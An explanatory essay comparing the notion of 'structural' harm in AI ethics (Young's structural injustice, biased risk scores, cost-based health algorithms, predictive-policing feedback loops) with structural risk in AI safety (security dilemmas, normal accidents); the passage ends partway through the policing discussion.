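# Structural injustice in AI ethics and structural risk in AI safety

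## What "structural" means in the two fields

AI ethics is the study of the moral questions raised by building and using artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns who bears the harms: which applicants a hiring program rejects, whose neighbourhoods a police forecast singles out, and who labels the training data and for what pay. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. It focuses mostly on very large harms, such as a system that escapes its developers' control or a war that AI makes more likely. Many researchers work in both fields, but the two literatures are largely separate and borrow from largely separate older disciplines.

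AI ethics and AI safety have both borrowed the word "structural". Roughly, a structural harm comes from the way a situation is arranged, and has either no culprit or one whose removal would change little. The usual responses, such as punishing the wrongdoer or repairing the faulty program, therefore won't address its cause. So it matters whether the two fields have identified the same kind of harm or have taken the same word from different sources.

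### Structure and agency

Social scientists use "structure" for the rules, incentives, resources and positions within which people and organisations act, and "agency" for the choices people make within them. A tenant exercises agency when she picks the cheapest flat she can find. Rents, her wage and eviction law are part of the structure in which she chooses.

In the collection *What Is Structural Injustice?* (edited by Browne and McKeown, 2024), the political theorist Maeve McKeown traces the dispute over whether social structures or individuals explain social outcomes to two camps in the nineteenth century. Collectivists held that society is separate from its members and shapes them. Individualists replied that we can observe only what individuals do, so theories about "society" are conjecture. McKeown follows the sociologist Margaret Archer in rejecting both views because each treats only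 one side as a cause. Archer holds that social structures influence people, who can change those structures over time.

A structural explanation accounts for an outcome by the arrangement people are in, rather than by any individual's character or motives. The philosopher Sally Haslanger develops this idea in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2015), using an example from Alan Garfinkel (1981). A teacher decides before the final exam to grade on a curve, with one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful paper and gets the A. Those qualities alone don't adequately explain her grade, because if ten students had written original and thoughtful papers, nine of them would still have gone without an A. Mary got the A because her paper was the best. Effort and talent determine who gets the A, but not how many As there are, because the teacher fixed that number before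 the exam.

Without the curve, each of the fifty students could receive any of three grades, so there would be 3^50 possible grade sheets, or about 7 × 10^23. Under the curve, there are fifty ways to choose the A student and then C(49, 24) ways to choose the Bs, which gives about 3 × 10^15 sheets. The curve therefore allows only about one in 227 million of the possible sheets, whatever the students write.

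Garfinkel's wider point is that an explanation answers a question, and that the question always contains a contrast, stated or implied. The difference between their papers explains why Mary and not Bob got the A, but the curve explains why 49 people did not get one. Telling the whole class to work harder would be good advice for each student who took it, but it would not increase the number of As.

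Haslanger thinks the two sorts of answer are compatible. She uses a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in whose example a man named Clyde stands up when the Queen enters the room. The Queen's entrance is the triggering cause, which explains why he stands up at that moment. The etiquette between monarch and subject is the structuring cause, which explains why he stands rather than claps or takes off his hat. Clyde acts freely, and anyone else in his position would probably do the same.

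Her social case is a couple, Larry and Lisa, who are equal in talent, education and experience and have no prejudice about who should do what at home. When they have a baby, they cannot afford decent childcare. Women where they live earn on average 75% of what men earn, so it is reasonable for Lisa to be the one who cuts back. Larry then gains experience and bargaining power, employers who see many such couples come to trust women less with demanding jobs, and the pay gap persists. It is true that Lisa left work because she wanted what was best for her family, but this does not explain why women with quite different temperaments and histories make the same decision. It also makes the result look like a private preference that others should simply respect.

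Individualists object, in an argument Haslanger takes from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, that it is hard to see how a structure could influence people except through their psychology, in which case their psychology explains what they do. Haslanger can grant that Lisa's beliefs about her options play a part, but the structure still explains why she has those beliefs and why others in her position share them. That reply seems good enough for explaining a pattern across many people. It is weaker for a single decision, and Haslanger admits in a footnote that parts of the subject still confuse her. A later account by the philosopher of science Lauren Ross treats social structure as a causal constraint, which at least gives it a definite place among causes.

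The grading example can mislead because a teacher chose the curve and could drop it, while no one person chose Lisa's situation or could end it. So a structural explanation does not by itself show that nobody is responsible. That depends on whether anyone has the power to change the structure.

### From institutional racism to structural injustice

AI ethics inherited the word from people trying to explain why the same groups keep suffering when nobody seems to be inflicting it. Kwame Ture, then known as Stokely Carmichael, and the political scientist Charles V. Hamilton gave an early version of this explanation in *Black Power* (1967). The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in Browne and McKeown's collection, quotes their comparison of two kinds of death in Birmingham, Alabama. When white terrorists bomb a black church and kill children, that is individual racism, and most of the country deplores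 it. Ture and Hamilton use the term institutional racism for the deaths of five hundred black babies each year in the same city for lack of proper food, shelter and medical care. Wolff notes that, in their account, white Americans' sense of superior group position helps to sustain institutional racism, so attitudes still play a part.

Two years later, the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung (1969) reached much the same distinction by a different route in *Violence, peace and peace research*. He wanted to define peace as the absence of violence, but he thought that if violence meant only deliberate bodily harm, some highly unacceptable societies would count as peaceful. He therefore defined violence more broadly, as whatever keeps people's actual condition below what is possible with the knowledge and resources of their time. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth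 century was probably unavoidable and so not violence, but the same death today would be violence because the medicine to prevent it exists.

Galtung calls violence personal or direct when a person commits it, and structural when there is no such actor. In his example, a husband who beats his wife commits personal violence, but when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance, the violence is structural. He gives "social injustice" as another name for structural violence, and in a footnote he equates his distinction with Carmichael's. He also saw what would become the main moral difficulty. Ethics and law tie guilt to intention, so a system of ethics aimed at intended harm will catch lesser wrongs and miss greater ones.

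Neither work says much about how a structure persists when no one runs it. The sociologist Anthony Giddens argued in 1979 that structure consists of rules and resources, and that people reproduce it whenever they use those rules and resources, just as someone who speaks a grammatical English sentence unintentionally helps keep the language going. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young adopted Giddens's idea that structures exist only in action and made it part of her account of structural injustice, her term for social processes that put large groups under threat of domination or deprivation while widening the options of others.

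McKeown thinks this borrowing was a mistake. Before a boss and an employee have spoken, the boss already has the power to dismiss the employee, because the organisation and its formal rules have put her in that position. Defining structure as only what people do from day to day leaves out such positions and the interests that go with them. This matters in practice because the more a structure is understood as everybody's habit, the harder it is to single out the people who could change it.

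### From the causes of war to AI risk

AI safety got the word from scholars with a different question, why disasters that no one wants happen to people who are trying to avoid them. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), started from the observation that international history stays much the same. Nations' purposes, weapons and alliances change, but "similarity of outcomes prevails despite changes in the agents that produce them" (quoted in John Ruggie's review, *Continuity and Transformation*). Waltz concluded that forces at the level of the whole system produced this similarity, and he criticised earlier theories as reductionist. He thought the system's most important feature was anarchy, which here means that no authority above states makes and enforces rules between them.

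Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, had already described how anarchy causes harm even if every state is content with the status quo. Many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but a navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping lanes was also large enough to raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended.

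The general form of this trouble is the collective action problem, in which each party does best by taking an action that leaves them all worse off than if none had taken it. Jervis quotes something close to an example, a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be gone. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. Nicholson concluded that Britain was better off building, on balance, but Jervis points out that he never mentioned the possibility that neither side might build.

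Jervis distinguishes this sort of problem from a milder one that he takes from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, so none gains by deserting as long as the others stay, but a hunter will desert if he doubts that they will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a collective action problem, a player gains by defecting even when certain that the other will cooperate. Reassurance may be enough to keep the hunters at their posts, but cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once requires changing what each side stands to gain or lose.

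The definition does not require that the people harmed belong to a particular group. Wolff mentions traffic gridlock, and the smoke that settles when every household burns wood gathered in the forest. In both cases, each person does what suits them and the result harms them all. He calls this structural harm, but not injustice.

The sociologist Charles Perrow came to the subject through engineering failures. In *Normal Accidents*, he traced the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to four separate failures and concluded that neither operator error nor bad engineering fully explained it. He argued that some systems have parts that interact in ways nobody planned for and operators cannot quickly understand, and are also tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. Accidents in such systems are "normal" in the sense that one will eventually happen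 however careful the staff are. Where the possible damage is great enough, Perrow would have society abandon, scale back or redesign the system.

The idea entered discussion of AI risk with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's short article *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), which argued that AI can increase danger by changing the incentives people face, even if nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. They don't name Waltz, Jervis or Perrow, so the connection to these earlier writers is through shared ideas. The connection to Jervis is easy to see, because one of their questions is whether a technology makes defensive and offensive moves harder to tell apart. The connection to Perrow is weaker, because his accidents could happen in a plant with no competitors, whereas the pressure that most concerns Zwetsloot and Dafoe comes from rivals.

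Both lineages test whether something is structural by asking whether the harm would go away if the people or their motives changed. Haslanger argues that structural injustices may persist even when people's attitudes change, Waltz that outcomes recur even when the states change, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. But the word does not always describe the same thing. Galtung applies "structural" to the harm itself, while Jervis applies it to the cause. Galtung therefore counts war as direct violence, the opposite of structural, because there are people who do the killing. Jervis gives a structural explanation of the same war, because a situation that none of those people chose may have driven them to kill.

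Both fields use the word "structural", but they may not mean the same thing by it. When a critic of a biased welfare system and an analyst of an arms race both call a harm structural, they may have in mind different mechanisms, different kinds of victims, different ways of assigning responsibility, and different remedies.

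## How social structures produce injustice without a wrongdoer

Most current writing on structural injustice starts from Iris Marion Young's account, which she developed in lectures and essays in the early 2000s and in *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011. She argues mainly from two cases, a woman looking for a flat and the international clothing trade.

### Sandy

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, describes Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer has bought her run-down apartment building in the central city and plans to turn it into condominiums. Sandy doesn't much mind at first, because the rent was too high and her bus commute took more than three hours a day. She looks for a home nearer the mall, but most of the housing there is single-family homes and the few apartments are very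 expensive. Most of the suburban apartments she could afford are on the other side of the city. She decides she will need a car and will have to pay for it with some of the money she had meant for rent. She also applies for a housing subsidy, which has a wait of about two years.

After two months Sandy settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from work, where the children will have the bedroom and she will sleep on a fold-out bed. The landlord requires the usual deposit of three months' rent, but she has already spent her savings on the down payment for the car. She can't take the apartment and now faces homelessness.

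Nobody in the story treats Sandy badly, and one letting agent makes a special effort to help her. Young argues that Sandy is not at fault either, since she has a steady job, looks after her children and follows the rules. Her situation also differs from bad luck, such as a lightning strike, because anyone could predict that a city with a healthy market economy and no large-scale non-profit housing would have too few decent cheap homes. The shortage comes from the normal conduct of renters, buyers, lenders, developers, planners and regulators. Someone who buys a renovated flat in the centre may well know that such purchases help to push out tenants like Sandy, but no one can say that this particular purchase caused her landlord to sell.

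According to the review essay *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young's 2011 book grants that Sandy's past decisions contributed to her trouble, but calls such facts "not very relevant to the judgment of injustice". Young is concerned with whether anyone should be in such an exposed position. Much as with the grading curve, Sandy's prudence affects whether she is among the people who go without a home, while the supply of cheap homes affects how many people do. The parallel isn't perfect, because nobody fixes the number of flats the way the teacher fixed the number of As. If tenants with better wages led developers to build more, individual effort would also shrink the shortage.

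Virginia Mantouvalou, a scholar of labour law, raises a more serious objection in Browne and McKeown's collection. She argues that Young wrongly finds no fault with the state. She compares Sandy's case with the true story of Marcell, who worked hard to get off welfare and gain a university education, but state bureaucracy kept him in poverty. Mantouvalou traces such cases to specific legal rules that look legitimate but leave workers vulnerable to exploitation by private employers. *State Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, gives a similar account of a worker called Toni. The rules in that case are meant to make the labour market more flexible and encourage people to work, but they trap people in jobs that don't cover their basic needs.

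Mantouvalou seems to have a point. A badly designed benefit rule is nothing like Young's own example of a wrong by the state, Robert Mugabe's decision to raze shantytowns in Zimbabwe, but somebody did write the rule. Young also mentions that many European countries do more than the United States to correct their housing markets, which suggests that American legislators could have done more for Sandy. The lack of a villain in Sandy's story doesn't mean that nobody could have prevented what happened to her.

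### The garment chain

*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes the factories that make clothes for shops in North America and Europe. Most of the workers are women and girls, some as young as 13 or 14. In peak season they typically work ten to sixteen hours a day. Workers who are too ill to come in often lose their jobs. Employers threaten, sack, beat or even kill workers who try to organise. Pay is often far below the legal minimum.

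The big retailers rarely own these factories. Young takes an example from the economists Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman, who traced the department store J.C. Penney's supply chain in the Philippines. The store buys from an American importer, which passes the specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hires a local contractor, who divides the work among many small factories, and these send some of it out to people sewing at home. Around 2001, J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and Nordstrom had over 50,000 contractors and subcontractors. The workers' wages often come to under 6 per cent of the retail price.

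Factory workers' wages account for less than $1.20 of the price of a $20 shirt, so doubling them would add less than $1.20 if every firm in between passed on the increase and nothing more. Few shoppers would mind. But the factory owner sells to an exporter who can buy elsewhere, so the same increase could lose him the order.

Owners in this position say they have little choice about wages and cannot afford time off or better ventilation, because rivals constantly try to undercut them and they are already close to insolvency. The exporters press them to deliver, and the brands press the exporters. Young thinks the owners' explanation is often plausible. Some governments of poor countries similarly say they have to offer investors low taxes and light regulation because other poor countries do.

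Young doesn't excuse everyone on these grounds. She says that owners who break labour law deserve punishment and that states deserve blame for letting sweatshops exist. The garment chain therefore has many wrongdoers, but the injustice is structural because removing any one of them changes so little. For each factory that closes, Young expects two more to open elsewhere. Would the harm have been prevented if one person or firm had behaved differently? This question can be called the single-agent counterfactual, and for a small factory owner the answer is mostly no.

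The answer is less clear for a firm the size of J.C. Penney. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* makes a related objection, that ordinary ideas of liability apply further up the supply chain than Young allows. If a brand's demands for faster turnaround and ever-lower costs are part of why an owner won't make his factory safe, both have contributed to the worker's injury, and blaming the owner does not clear the brand.

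### Young's definition

Young defines structural injustice as occurring when social processes threaten large groups with domination or deprivation while widening the options of others. Deprivation here means lacking what one needs to develop and use one's abilities. The wider options may be the power to dominate or abundant resources. In the 2011 version of the definition, "a wide range of opportunities" replaces abundant resources.

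Domination and deprivation differ. A garment worker with no written contract, whose boss keeps poor records of her hours, has little recourse when he underpays her, so she is largely under his domination. Sandy is not in anyone's power to that degree, but she is deprived of a decent home that she can afford. The threat of either domination or deprivation is enough for injustice. If a cousin took Sandy in at the last minute, she would still have suffered the injustice of being at risk of homelessness for lack of a deposit.

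The other half of the definition covers those who benefit, such as the condominium buyers, who get a flat near the centre, and the well-known brands, which Young says usually make handsome profits. She objects to how a particular set of constraints affects people's opportunities, not to constraint itself, because every social structure both constrains and enables people.

Jonathan Wolff, in Browne and McKeown's collection, doubts that the second half of Young's formula belongs in a definition of structural injustice. He says domination may well require someone who dominates, but people can be deprived without anyone gaining by it. He also thinks that requiring someone to gain removes the puzzle that made the idea interesting. If someone profits from Sandy's loss, that person has an obvious duty to compensate her, and the case starts to look like an ordinary wrong. He would therefore treat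 Young's formula as one sufficient condition for structural injustice and emphasize severe vulnerability.

Wolff also complains that Young makes structural injustice sound zero-sum, with a gain for every loss. That seems a little unfair to her wording, which says that the same processes help some people and threaten others, not that the gains come out of the losses. But his main point holds, because a structure that leaves a large group destitute and benefits nobody would fail Young's definition, read strictly, and it is hard to see why it would be any less unjust because nobody benefits.

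### What keeps the structure in place

Young thinks these results last, though hardly anyone wants them, partly because institutions enforce their rules with sanctions and partly because incentives make some courses of action more attractive than others. The factory owner who raises wages when competitors do not is an example. Wolff finds the general point in Marx, who thought an employer who pays above the market rate will most likely go out of business. Young also thinks most people follow accepted conventions out of habit, without reflection, while concentrating on what they are trying to get done. In the clothing trade, they take it for granted that fashions change with the season and that a brand will devote more money and attention to its image than to the people who sew for it.

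Past decisions also leave physical traces, such as the highways and rail lines Young mentions, which now limit where someone like Sandy can live and still get to work. Some expectations are also self-fulfilling. People believe that suburbs are safer and more comfortable than city centres, so they move there, and better schools and shops follow them. The city neighbourhoods lose residents and money and become less safe and comfortable, as people expected. This is a feedback loop, a process whose outputs become its later inputs. Sandy is caught in it because she shares the general view of suburbs but can't afford to live in one.

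In Browne and McKeown's collection, Sally Haslanger asks why unjust systems are so durable. She thinks we can explain this without supposing that people are naturally selfish or hostile to outsiders. One reason she gives is that people need others to understand them. Every society has a cultural technē, her term for the shared words, symbols, stories and default assumptions that let people coordinate. Anyone who departs too far from it risks being misunderstood or having their place in the group doubted.

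These meanings also shape the world in ways that seem to confirm them. In Haslanger's example, where people don't think of grasshoppers as food, farmers don't raise them, shops don't stock them and nobody learns to cook them, so they still don't seem like food. An unjust practice can look natural in the same way. Wolff adds that a missing word can have a similar effect, and quotes the philosopher Alison Jaggar, who recalls that as a young woman she could not articulate many of her perceptions because terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape" did not yet exist.

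Haslanger's remaining reasons are power and material conditions. Social practices distribute money, status and knowledge, and the people who get the most can use them to keep their positions. Where police or vigilantes may use violence against those who step out of their roles, most people understandably stay in them. As for material conditions, a teacher whose classroom has desks bolted to the floor in rows will find it easier to lecture than to run a discussion until someone unbolts them.

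None of this fully explains why unintended side effects fall so often on the same people. Wolff suggests that practices go through a kind of selection. Powerful people notice and change practices whose unintended consequences hurt them, but they may not notice or care when the consequences hurt only others. Over time, the practices that survive are the ones that suit the powerful, though nobody planned it. Wolff offers this as a general tendency and does not test it on a particular history, but it fills a gap in Young's account.

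Separate arrangements can also combine to do harm that none would do alone. Haslanger's *Systemic and Structural Injustice* (2023) distinguishes structures that are bad in themselves from those that are bad only in combination with others. The deposit rule in Sandy's story looks like the second kind. She might have managed the deposit of three months' rent if she had not just had to buy a car because cheap housing was far from her job.

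### When structural harm is unjust

So far the account explains how a harm can arise without a culprit, but not why that harm is an injustice. In her lecture, Young says that Sandy's difficulties have social causes and, for readers who would dispute that this makes them unjust, assumes that it does. Estlund (2020) calls the underlying question the culprit problem: how can something be wrong, and not merely bad, if nobody did wrong?

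According to Wolff, a structural injustice has four elements: a social structure, a mechanism or process that keeps it in place, significant harm or a risk of it to a group, and a reason for regarding that harm as unjust. A case with only the first three is a structural harm.

Wolff's cases of harm without injustice are the traffic jam and the household smoke from the previous section. In his first version the smoke came from coal, but someone could object that coal merchants profit from it, so he switched to fallen wood, which no one makes money from. He thinks there is a strong case for doing something about the smoke even if no one can complain of injustice.

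He suggests three conditions that could make such a harm an injustice, without claiming that the list is complete. The most obvious is that the harm falls on people who are already badly off. The second, which he takes from John Rawls, is that it upsets legitimate expectations, as when families move to a district for its bus service and the operator cuts the route at very short notice. The third is gross disproportion, as when a small and otherwise sensible change in the tax code puts small companies out of business. Shopkeepers who lose trade to the internet but still make a decent living are a doubtful case.

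All of these reasons concern the people who suffer, so they can hold even where nobody acted wrongly. This partly answers Estlund's problem, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks that only actions can be wrong. Sankaran (2021) criticizes that view in *Structural Injustice and the Tyranny of the Scales*, arguing that judging agents and their actions one at a time misses morally important features of society that appear only at large scale. Sankaran supports this with historical cases in which different institutions led to morally different outcomes although people's motives were the same.

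### Is "structural" a lazy word?

Wolff is sympathetic to the idea of structural injustice but thinks it can mislead people. Calling an injustice structural can be lazy, even condescending, when someone does it to sound more sophisticated than people who look for simpler causes. It can also lead to despair if the structure seems too large for anyone to change.

People also apply structural explanations selectively. Wolff cites the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's study of white working-class Trump voters, who felt that black and Hispanic Americans and immigrants were getting ahead of them unfairly. They blamed their own shrinking prospects on the way society was arranged. Wolff observes that people who see themselves as victims of social arrangements seldom explain other groups' troubles the same way, and instead attribute them to those groups' behaviour.

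The best reply to the charge of laziness is to require Wolff's four elements, especially the mechanism. Anyone who calls a harm structural should be able to explain what keeps producing it, whether the complaint is a Trump voter's or Sandy's. Young's own cases meet this standard to different degrees. Sandy's story names plausible causes, but it is fiction and doesn't show how much the deposit rule matters compared with wages or bus routes. The garment supply chain is much better documented, and the evidence shows how pressure passes from one firm to the next.

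Structural injustice need not lead to despair. If structures exist only in people's actions, as Young holds, people can in principle change them. Wolff compares changing a social structure to fixing a house. In 1914 the social reformer Maud Pember Reeves wrote of London homes so infested with bugs that burning them down seemed the only cure, but builders can often repair a structural fault and leave most of the house standing. Wolff adds that Sandy can't wait for structures to be replaced or repaired, because she needs somewhere to live now.

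### Untraceability

Young says repeatedly that we cannot trace which people's actions produced which part of a structural outcome. Jude Browne, in the collection she edited with McKeown, proposes to make this untraceability the defining feature of structural injustice, and admits that her definition is stricter than anything in Young's work. Sankaran (2021), in *"Structural Injustice" as an analytical tool*, starts from a similar idea, describing structural injustices as those we can't attribute to particular actions by bad actors.

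For Browne, structural injustice arises when people pursue their own ends in legal and morally accepted ways. Her example is Rosa, who rents a house in the London suburbs because she has to be within reach of her job in the centre. Rosa adds a little to the demand that prices poorer people out, but nobody could trace a particular family's homelessness to her lease. The philosophers Madison Powers and Ruth Faden also count human trafficking, police misconduct and voter suppression as structural injustices. Browne would not, because each involves acts that we can trace to somebody, even if poverty made the victims easier to exploit.

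Andrea Sangiovanni challenges this kind of view with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is wired to a torture machine with fifty million switches, each of which also turns on the lights in somebody's house. No single switch makes a noticeable difference to him, but together they cause severe pain, and the householders know it. Sangiovanni thinks their indifference is objectionable however small each contribution is. If ordinary life is like this, structural injustice has very many wrongdoers.

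Browne replies that ordinary life differs from this example, which specifies how everyone is wired together. We know exactly who is connected to the man, and the householders could get together and change the circuit. In Sandy's case, nobody knows exactly who is connected to her, and Rosa can't just withdraw, because she has to live somewhere.

The reply answers the example, but Browne's definition still has the awkward consequence that an injustice might stop being structural because an investigator found better data, even though nothing had changed for its victims. This is because whether we can trace a harm depends partly on our records and methods. Browne seems willing to accept something like this, since she expects structural injustices to turn into ones with someone at fault, and criticises Young's account as too static to allow for it.

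Her definition also excludes much of the garment chain, including the beatings and illegal wages, because we can say who is responsible for them. It may exclude the brands' contracts too. That leaves mainly consumers' shopping and the general pressure of prices. McKeown has no reason to exclude any of this, because she recognises a deliberate kind of structural injustice that powerful agents maintain for their own benefit. Wolff takes a position in between. He accepts that powerful people build some of these structures on purpose, but thinks that others, including the one that traps Sandy, arise without anyone choosing them.

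## How AI systems carry structural injustice forward

Early work on unfair AI mostly looked for the fault inside the program. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, mention a recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Researchers responded with mathematical measures of fairness, most of which compare a system's decisions or mistakes across groups, and with ways of adjusting a program until the groups' results match. By this standard, a system is fair if it works equally well for everyone. AI ethicists influenced by Young doubt this, because a program can meet the standard and still pass on the kind of disadvantage Sandy faced.

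### Why equal accuracy is not enough

American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit new crimes. In 2016, the news site ProPublica reported that black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher-risk and then not reoffend. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

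Both claims can be true at once. Suppose that 60 per cent of people labelled high-risk reoffend and 20 per cent of people labelled low-risk do, whichever group they belong to. In the first group of 100 people, 50 are labelled high-risk. Forty of the 100 reoffend (30 labelled high-risk and 10 labelled low-risk). Of the 60 who don't, 20 were labelled high-risk, which is a third. In the second group of 100, only 10 are labelled high-risk. Twenty-four of the 100 reoffend (6 labelled high-risk and 18 labelled low-risk). Of the 76 who don't, 4 were labelled high-risk, which is about 5 per cent. A high-risk label implies the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are about six times as likely to have been labelled high-risk in the first group as in the second.

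The mismatch arises because the two groups reoffend at different rates. *Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 proof by Alexandra Chouldechova that several common fairness measures cannot all be satisfied at once when such rates differ. Choosing between the measures is therefore a social and political decision, and it does not explain why the rates differ.

Madaio and colleagues write about schools, where researchers have checked, for instance, whether software that detects boredom or frustration is as accurate for rural pupils as for urban ones. They object that such checks assume the software benefits pupils and test only whether everyone gets a fair share of the benefit. The checks don't examine who defined "ability", or whom a system might harm when it works exactly as intended.

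Three papers from 2022 connect these doubts to Young's theory. Himmelreich and Lim (2022), in *AI and Structural Injustice*, start from the idea that fairness means treating like cases alike. On this view, an employer who hires Emily and turns down Lakisha acts unfairly if the two are alike in every way that matters. But Emily may have the better CV because of advantages she would not have had in a just society, and it is hard to tell which differences between the two women come from such advantages. A fairness measure needs a list of the differences that may count, and no one can derive that list from the data.

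Himmelreich and Lim also argue that fair treatment may do little for justice. A university that admits everyone above a certain test score applies one rule to all, but shuts out people whose schools never prepared them for the test. Small disadvantages also accumulate: a risk score that is slightly too low may not matter much to a patient who can argue with her doctor, but it adds to her other disadvantages, and an audit of a single system won't measure the total.

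Lin and Chen argue that AI bias exists when AI systems interact with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse. They follow medical AI through its development and find that many problems arise before there is a finished program to measure. In the United States, research on cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, gets 3.4 times as much funding per patient as research on sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects black people and is about as severe. A program that diagnoses cystic fibrosis equally well in every group would pass a fairness test, but people with sickle cell anaemia would still have no program. After release, a rich hospital may use a diagnostic system to assist its doctors, while a poor hospital relies on the system because it has too few doctors.

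Lin and Chen also describe harms that don't concern how resources are distributed. One self-tracking health app had no way to record menstruation, which implied that women's health was unimportant. Lin and Chen propose that developers ask who took part in decisions about a system and whether the system reduces or reinforces existing power imbalances.

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness and structural injustice*, argues that most measures of algorithmic fairness rest on ideals of distributive justice, which concern how a society should share out benefits and burdens. These measures therefore address who gets a loan or parole, but leave out the institutions that put people in such different positions beforehand. Kasirzadeh concludes that algorithmic fairness, in its current scope, does not accommodate structural injustice.

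*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) defends a narrower role for the measures, arguing that they show how far decisions depart from a just distribution, not whether the distribution is just. It considers structural injustice only as far as a system's own data can reveal it. This seems to concede much of Kasirzadeh's point, because data about loan applicants don't cover people who never applied.

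The measures can still help. The recruiting tool that marked down women needed fixing, and Lin and Chen say technical methods should be part of the response. But better mathematics will not resolve the problem Himmelreich and Lim raise about like cases, because that would require knowing how people would have turned out in a society that doesn't exist.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

These writers most often cite a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. American hospitals run outpatient programmes for people with chronic conditions and complex needs, and they use algorithms to decide whom to invite. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the risk scores from one widely used algorithm with patients' medical costs and health.

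The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost. It did so without significant racial bias, since black and white patients with the same score went on to have the same average costs. But the American health system spends less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

Suppose, for example, that the health system spends $5,000 a year on each of a white patient's chronic conditions and $4,000 on each of a black patient's, and that the programme admits anyone with predicted costs of at least $20,000. A white patient gets in with four conditions, but a black patient needs five. This happens even if every prediction is accurate, because the error lies in using cost to measure need.

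Himmelreich and Lim write that more than 46 per cent of black patients should have received the extra help and that only 17.7 per cent did. They have probably misread the figures, since a programme for the patients with the most complex needs would hardly suit nearly half of all black patients. More likely, 17.7 per cent of the patients selected for the programme were black, and about 46 per cent would have been if the algorithm had ranked people by illness, which is still a large gap.

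Himmelreich and Lim offer several hypotheses for why less money goes to black patients. Doctors may respond less to black patients' needs because of unconscious stereotypes. In many parts of the United States, white patients live closer to medical facilities. Black Americans also trust the medical system less, and people who distrust it use it less. Researchers often trace that distrust to the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men's syphilis untreated, but too few black Americans know of the study for it to be the direct explanation. Himmelreich and Lim don't estimate how much each factor contributes. Most of the factors would lower spending even if no doctor or hospital meant any harm, and the algorithm gave black patients a lower place in the queue because less was spent on them.

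The damage could also repeat. A patient who misses out on the programme gets less care, so her recorded costs stay low. If the developer retrains the algorithm on those costs, she will get a low score again.

No single person could have prevented Sandy's trouble, but the algorithm's designer could have prevented the unfair ranking by choosing a measure of illness as the target. The single-agent counterfactual therefore holds for the ranking but not for the unequal spending behind it, which a different target would not have prevented.

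### Patrols that produce their own evidence

The health-care algorithm reproduced an existing inequality. Predictive policing programs, which use past incidents to decide where to send patrols, can perpetuate an error because the patrols collect data that the programs then use. Police learn of some crimes from residents' reports and of others only because an officer is present. Crimes of the second kind are recorded only in places where the program sent patrols.

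*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to show how these loops arise. Suppose two districts, A and B, have equal crime, but the police record contains 60 incidents from A and 40 from B. The model represents this record as an urn with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. Each day an officer draws a ball to decide which district to patrol, then puts it back. If she comes across a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. Nobody records anything in the district she didn't visit.

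She goes to A on 60 per cent of days and is as likely to find a crime there as in B, so the next ball she adds has a 60 per cent chance of being red. The expected number of red balls is then 60.6 out of 101, which is still 60 per cent. In general, if the urn holds n balls and a share p of them are red, the expected share after the next addition is (np + p)/(n + 1), which equals p. The expected share therefore stays at 60 per cent however many balls she adds, although the correct share is 50 per cent.

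In any one run, the share can drift, because a few lucky early finds attract more patrols. Ensign and colleagues show that it eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution (a curve over the range 0 to 1) whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the average is 60 per cent and the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points, so most runs end between 50 and 70 per cent. With only 6 and 4, the standard deviation is about 15 points, and about one run in four ends with B getting most of the patrols. A run can land on 50 per cent only by chance. An officer who chose the district by tossing a fair coin each morning would have ended up with an accurate record, because she would have visited both districts equally often.

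This would not count as AI bias under Lin and Chen's definition, because the expected inequality never grows. The exclusion seems unintended, since they also worry about systems that merely reproduce an inequality.

If crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. If the record is split evenly at first, so are the patrols, and B supplies 11 of every 21 new incidents, or 52.4 per cent, which is its true share of crime. B's share of the record then rises above half, so B gets more than half the patrols and supplies more than 52.4 per cent of the next incidents. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the record tends to 100 per cent even if B starts with the smaller share, so the old record makes no difference in the very long run.

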